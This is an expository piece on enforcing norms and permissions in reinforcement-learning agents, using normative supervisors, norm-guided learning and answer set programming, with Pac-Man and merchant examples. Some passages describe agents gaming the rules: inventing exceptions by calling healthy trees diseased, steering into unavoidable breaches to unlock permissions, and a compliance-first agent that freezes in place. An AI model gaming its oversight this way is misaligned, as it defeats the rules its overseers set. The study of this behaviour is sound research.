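A ranking settles conflicts between written norms. Tulcan's value-based bolt, an extension of the ordered one, also lets the values behind the norms excuse a violation. Suppose the ban on cutting exists to protect the woods, and the merchant finds a diseased tree that will infect the others. Because no rule mentions disease, an ordered bolt would make the merchant leave the tree standing, but cutting it down would serve the value that justifies the ban.

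The phrase "permitted violation" does not specify which kind of priority the values have. If the merchant still loses points for cutting the diseased tree, it has a reason to avoid parts of the wood with diseased trees. If it loses nothing, the value has worked like a strong permission that nobody issued. The second option seems better in this case, but it conflicts with van der Torre and Tan's principle that a violation is excused only when a more specific norm overrides the rule. An agent that can excuse itself by appealing to values also has more ways to treat an ordinary breach as an exception. For example, a merchant that earns 50 points for every load of wood has an incentive to classify healthy trees as diseased.

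## Working out which rules are overridden before assigning costs

An agent that decides for itself whether an exception applies has an incentive to decide in its own favor. A designer can avoid this by having a separate program hold the written rules and work out which ones still apply in the current situation. The program tells the agent only whether an action is forbidden, so all exceptions are accounted for before any cost is assigned.

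### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues first presented a program of this kind, the normative supervisor, in 2021 and describe it in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). The supervisor runs before every move of an agent that has learned to play a game.

1. A translator turns the labels of the current state into facts. For the merchant at its first tree, these are at_tree and ¬has_wood.
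2. Another translator adds the norms as rules of defeasible deontic logic (DDL), with each permission written as a defeater.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden after all defeats.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions from the agent's list. If one action is obligatory, it leaves only that one.
5. The agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest estimated reward.

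When the merchant has no wood, the defeater blocks the ban, "extract" stays on the list, and the merchant cuts wood if it estimates that cutting is the best action. When it has wood, the ban removes "extract" from the list. The rules never change the merchant's reward, so the designer doesn't have to calculate a penalty.

Norms often refer to acts that are not among the agent's available actions. Pac-Man can only stop or move in four directions, so a ban on eating ghosts needs further rules about which moves count as eating. One of these rules forbids moving north if eating the ghost is forbidden and a frightened ghost could be in the square to the north. A single permission to eat the ghost disables all of these rules, because they depend on a prohibition that can no longer be proved.

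When every available action is forbidden, the supervisor assumes each action in turn is obligatory and runs the prover again. It scores each action by subtracting the number of rules defeated from the number applied, then returns the actions with the highest score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a 7th-century Mimamsa author, who preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

### Pac-Man with permissions

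Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in a Pac-Man maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. They trained the agent on 250 games and ran 1,000 test games for each set of norms. With no norms, it ate 0.87 ghosts of each colour per game and scored 1,608. Under the vegan rules, it ate 0.043 ghosts per game in total and scored 1,210, while its win rate stayed at about 91%. In nearly all the violations they examined, Pac-Man was stuck between two frightened ghosts.

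The "vegetarian" rules in this study forbid eating the blue ghost and contain no explicit permission. The researchers instead deleted the ban on eating the orange ghost, which made eating it weakly permitted, and the agent ate 0.79 orange ghosts per game.

Two further sets of norms use express permissions. Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one, it may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first. The supervisor records the first breach as a fact that persists until the game ends, and this fact activates the defeater that creates the exception.

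| Norms | Games won | Score | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | – | 43 |
| All-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1,232 | 55 | 97 |
| Switch | 90.6% | 1,216 | 57 | 68 |

Pac-Man ate 42 ghosts with permission under the all-or-nothing rules and 11 under the switch rules. Each permission took effect partway through a game, and the supervisor counted violations separately from ghosts eaten with permission.

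Neufeld and colleagues were struck that there were more first breaches than under the plain vegan rules. They think the agent learned from the rewards for permitted ghosts to get into positions where it could not avoid eating one. The figures are weak evidence for this, since 55 and 57 could easily differ from 43 by chance. But the incentive they describe is real, because a permission that starts with a breach makes the breach valuable. The supervisor stops Pac-Man from eating a ghost whenever there is an alternative, but it doesn't stop Pac-Man from walking into a spot where there is none.

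The supervisor can also ruin a good plan. In another test, the vegan rules barred Pac-Man from the squares with power pellets as well. Pac-Man can still win without entering them, but it won only 13.9% of its games. When the supervisor removed the agent's first choice of move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and it could stay there until a ghost caught it.

### Using the verdict as a punishment

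Neufeld addressed this problem by consulting the prover during training, a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, one for the game score and one for a compliance reward,

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives +∂_O ¬a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The tag +∂_O ¬a means that a is still forbidden after overridden rules are set aside, so doing a incurs a penalty. The size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, because doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty. The size does matter if the learner adds its estimates of compliance and task reward together, which requires a weight for compliance. The alternative is a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by compliance first and uses task reward only to break ties.

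The first tests used a grid of 15 squares with one blue ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent. Under further rules, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. Both ways of combining the estimates gave the same results.

| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
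| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Norm-guided | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Norm-guided, with permission to eat the ghost | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |

With the permission, the agent's results matched those of the agent without norms to every reported digit. The prover could no longer derive a prohibition, so the compliance reward was zero everywhere and only the score influenced the agent. This was an easy test because the permission had no condition and lifted the only prohibition in the code.

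The harder test used a large maze with two ghosts, where Pac-Man was permitted to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent could not store an estimate for every state, so it calculated estimates from a few features, including the number of ghosts within one step.

| Agent | Ghost feature | Score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-guided | both colours together | 1,226 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
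| Supervisor only | both colours together | 1,351 | 0.831 | 0.000 |
| Norm-guided | one per colour | 1,424 | 0.813 | 0.020 |

In the first row, the agent behaved as if nobody had issued the permission. The prover gave the right verdict for each colour, but the agent's features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour, so the penalties for orange ghosts made it avoid blue ones too. The supervised agent had the same limited features but used the permission correctly, because the supervisor reads the labels itself. Giving the norm-guided agent a feature for each colour solved the problem, but whoever added those features had to know that the exception depended on colour.

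The version that puts compliance first failed in this maze for another reason. Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost, much as the self-driving car stayed in its garage.

Under this method, the agent receives no penalty for violating a norm that a stronger one overrides. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. But if the agent's own actions led to the conflict, a reduced penalty might be appropriate, to teach it to avoid such conflicts. The prover's verdict can't be used to assign that penalty, because an overridden prohibition and one that never applied both result in zero.

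### Telling one breach from two

Norm-guided learning at first gave every forbidden action the same penalty, however many norms it broke. The pacifist merchant, for example, breaks the norm against being in a dangerous area whatever it does there. It also has a duty to negotiate with bandits by giving up its goods, so fighting them breaks a second norm. Because fighting and negotiating carried the same penalty, the merchant learned to fight and keep its goods.

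The repair begins with a new definition of a violation. The prover now receives the chosen action as one of its facts, and a violation occurs for each statement q that it can prove obligatory but cannot prove true. Fighting produces two violations and unloading the goods produces one. The learner compares actions in this order:

1. the best long-run compliance reward;
2. the fewest violations at the present step;
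3. the highest expected task reward.

With this change, the merchant unloads when the bandits attack. It can also break a rule now to avoid more violations later. On a map where avoiding the second dangerous area means having to pass through two others, it chose to enter the second.

The new definition needs no special provision for permissions. At the first tree, the prover cannot show that refraining is obligatory, so the cut adds nothing to the count. The definition also handles duties that the merchant can fulfil in several ways. Suppose both unloading and singing count as negotiating. The original supervisor checked only for forbidden actions, and since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, a rule that made unloading obligatory would have forbidden singing. Under the new definition, either action makes "negotiate" true, so neither is a violation.

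The program counts unmet requirements, not broken rules. If one rule bans all cutting and another bans cutting trees with nests, both require ¬extract, so a merchant with wood that cuts a tree with a nest commits one violation. The long-run reward is −1 for any step with a violation, however many violations it has. A merchant therefore prefers one step that breaks three norms to two equally distant steps that break one each. The count helps it choose between actions that are equally good in the long run, but it doesn't plan to minimise the total count.

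### A table in place of the prover

Running the prover at every step is slow because training can take thousands or millions of games, even though the prover needed only 1.1 milliseconds on average in the vegan Pac-Man tests. The verdict depends only on the action and the labels the norms mention, so a program can work out all the verdicts before training. It can store them in a table, called a normative filter, that lists the number of violations for each action under each combination of labels.

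The merchant's two norms about wood mention two labels, which gives four rows for the action "extract".

| at_tree | has_wood | Violations if the merchant extracts |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

This is close to compiling the rules into a guard, and the table grows just as fast with the number of labels.

For the pacifist merchant, the program built the table in 484 milliseconds, and using it cut training time by 99.54% on average. The reported saving over 500 training games is 729.28 milliseconds, which exceeds the time needed to build the table. That is only about 1.5 milliseconds per game, which seems too low for a prover that runs at every step, so the unit may be seconds, in which case the filter saves even more time.

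The supervisor's main limitation is that it can't reason about time. DDL evaluates a single moment, but the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset applies from the moment it leaves home. A supervisor that only removes forbidden actions can't enforce this duty, because if the merchant is still in the woods at sunset, no available action will get it to the market in time. The designer can add stored facts, as in the all-or-nothing rules, but then has to write the program that updates them and include them in the state the agent learns from. The restraining bolt uses automata for this.

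The count also gives all violations equal weight, even if the drafter considers one duty more important than another. The superiority relation can't correct this when the only way to the market leads through danger. Reaching the market and staying out of danger don't contradict each other, so DDL derives both duties.

### Exceptions by default, costs for the rest

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) keep the supervisor but replace its logic with answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, a programmer writes rules, and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy them.

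The first is default negation. "not p" holds when the program provides no evidence for p, whereas "−p" requires evidence that p is false. The second is the weak constraint, written

:~ A, B. [w:l]

which adds a penalty of w at level l to every answer set in which A and B both hold. The solver looks for the answer set with the lowest total at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties.

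Let F(a) stand for "a is forbidden". A prohibition with an exception becomes

:~ −F(a), not exception. [1:2]

An answer set that leaves out the prohibition incurs a penalty unless there is evidence of an exception, in which case the constraint no longer applies. For the merchant, the condition for the exception could be "not has_wood", which holds automatically when the label is missing. The DDL version needs a program to add ¬has_wood to the facts.

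Every encoding comes with the same set of rules. These let the solver try different combinations of duties and actions, and exclude any in which the agent does something forbidden or omits something obligatory. Small penalties at the lowest level discourage solutions that include duties no norm requires.

Their "weak vegan" Pac-Man shows how the parts work together. It must not eat the blue ghost, it must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost, and it must stop for one move after eating a ghost. Hatschka and colleagues put the protection of the blue ghost at level 3 and the other two duties at level 2. Leaving out the duty to stop, the main constraints are

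:~ −F(eat_blue). [1:3]

:~ −F(eat_orange), not exception. [1:2]

and they produce these penalties:

| Pac-Man's choice | No ghost eaten so far | One ghost already eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Eats neither ghost | 0 | 0 |
| Eats the orange ghost | 1 at level 2 | 0 |
| Eats the blue ghost | 1 at level 3 | 1 at level 3 |

Before Pac-Man has eaten anything, the solver selects a move that avoids both ghosts. If Pac-Man is trapped and must eat one, the solver selects the orange ghost, because any level 3 penalty is worse than a level 2 penalty. From then on the exception holds, so neither eating the orange ghost nor leaving it alone incurs a penalty. The solver allows either, as it should under a permission, and the agent's own estimates decide between them.

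The penalties also distinguish an exception from a breach. An answer set cannot contain both an act and a prohibition on it, so if the agent eats the orange ghost, the prohibition on eating it is missing whether the agent had an exception or broke the rule. An auditor who read only the list of duties could not tell the two cases apart, but only the breach incurs a penalty of 1. A duty that loses a conflict with another duty also counts as breached. For example, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child has to go to hospital. The duty to help the child is at a higher level, so she goes to the hospital, and missing the dinner still incurs a penalty of 1 at the lower level.

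In 1,000 games, the weak vegan agent ate 43 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones, won 89.9% of the time and scored 1,204 on average. Under the ordinary vegan rules, the agent with the ASP supervisor ate 18 orange ghosts and 13 blue ones. The shift towards orange ghosts and away from blue ones was intended, but the paper doesn't separate orange ghosts eaten under the exception from those eaten in breach of the rules.

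Hatschka and colleagues also compared their supervisor with the older one that uses SPINdle. Theirs was faster under the vegan rules, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds against 10.1. Under the vegetarian rules, it won fewer games (90.6% against 94%), and they suggest that their Pac-Man would rather lose than eat a blue ghost. But their figures for the older supervisor match a preliminary test of 100 games that Neufeld and colleagues report. In the full test of 1,000 games, the older supervisor won 89.3%, so the newer one did not win less often. The older supervisor also ate no blue ghosts in the full test, to two decimal places, so the newer one does not have the small advantage in avoiding them that Hatschka and colleagues claim.

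The main acknowledged drawback of this approach is the number of constraints, since even a simple duty can require many. Some duties are also awkward to express. For example, an agent that must make sure a child stays dry has to avoid splashing the child, but it may also have to keep the child indoors when it is about to rain, which requires looking ahead.

### What the verdict leaves out

SPINdle's log records which rules applied, which were defeated and which had false premises, so an auditor can find out why a cut was assigned no cost. Neufeld and colleagues used their supervisor's records to find out why a vegetarian Pac-Man had eaten a blue ghost without breaking any rule. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible before determining which ate the other. The researchers then wrote another rule to keep Pac-Man away from such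 positions.

A drafter can also amend the code by adding a single rule. With a supervisor, the change takes effect at the agent's next move, whereas norm-guided learning requires retraining, as does editing a guard. Even the supervised agent may need some new experience if the supervisor blocked every cut during training, because the merchant would have "extract" back on its list without having learned what a load of wood is worth.

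The learner receives the verdict without the reasons for it. As with a cost function, the verdict is zero both for an act that no norm mentions and for one that the owner has expressly permitted.

An agent with a supervisor but no norm-guided training doesn't get the supervisor's verdicts until it has to act. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads along a private road. The supervisor stops it at the entrance and it has to turn back, whereas a car that had learned from the prohibition would have chosen another route at the start. Permissions raise a similar problem. If residents may use the road, a resident's car that was trained to avoid private roads will still take a longer route and never reach the entrance, where the supervisor would have let it through.
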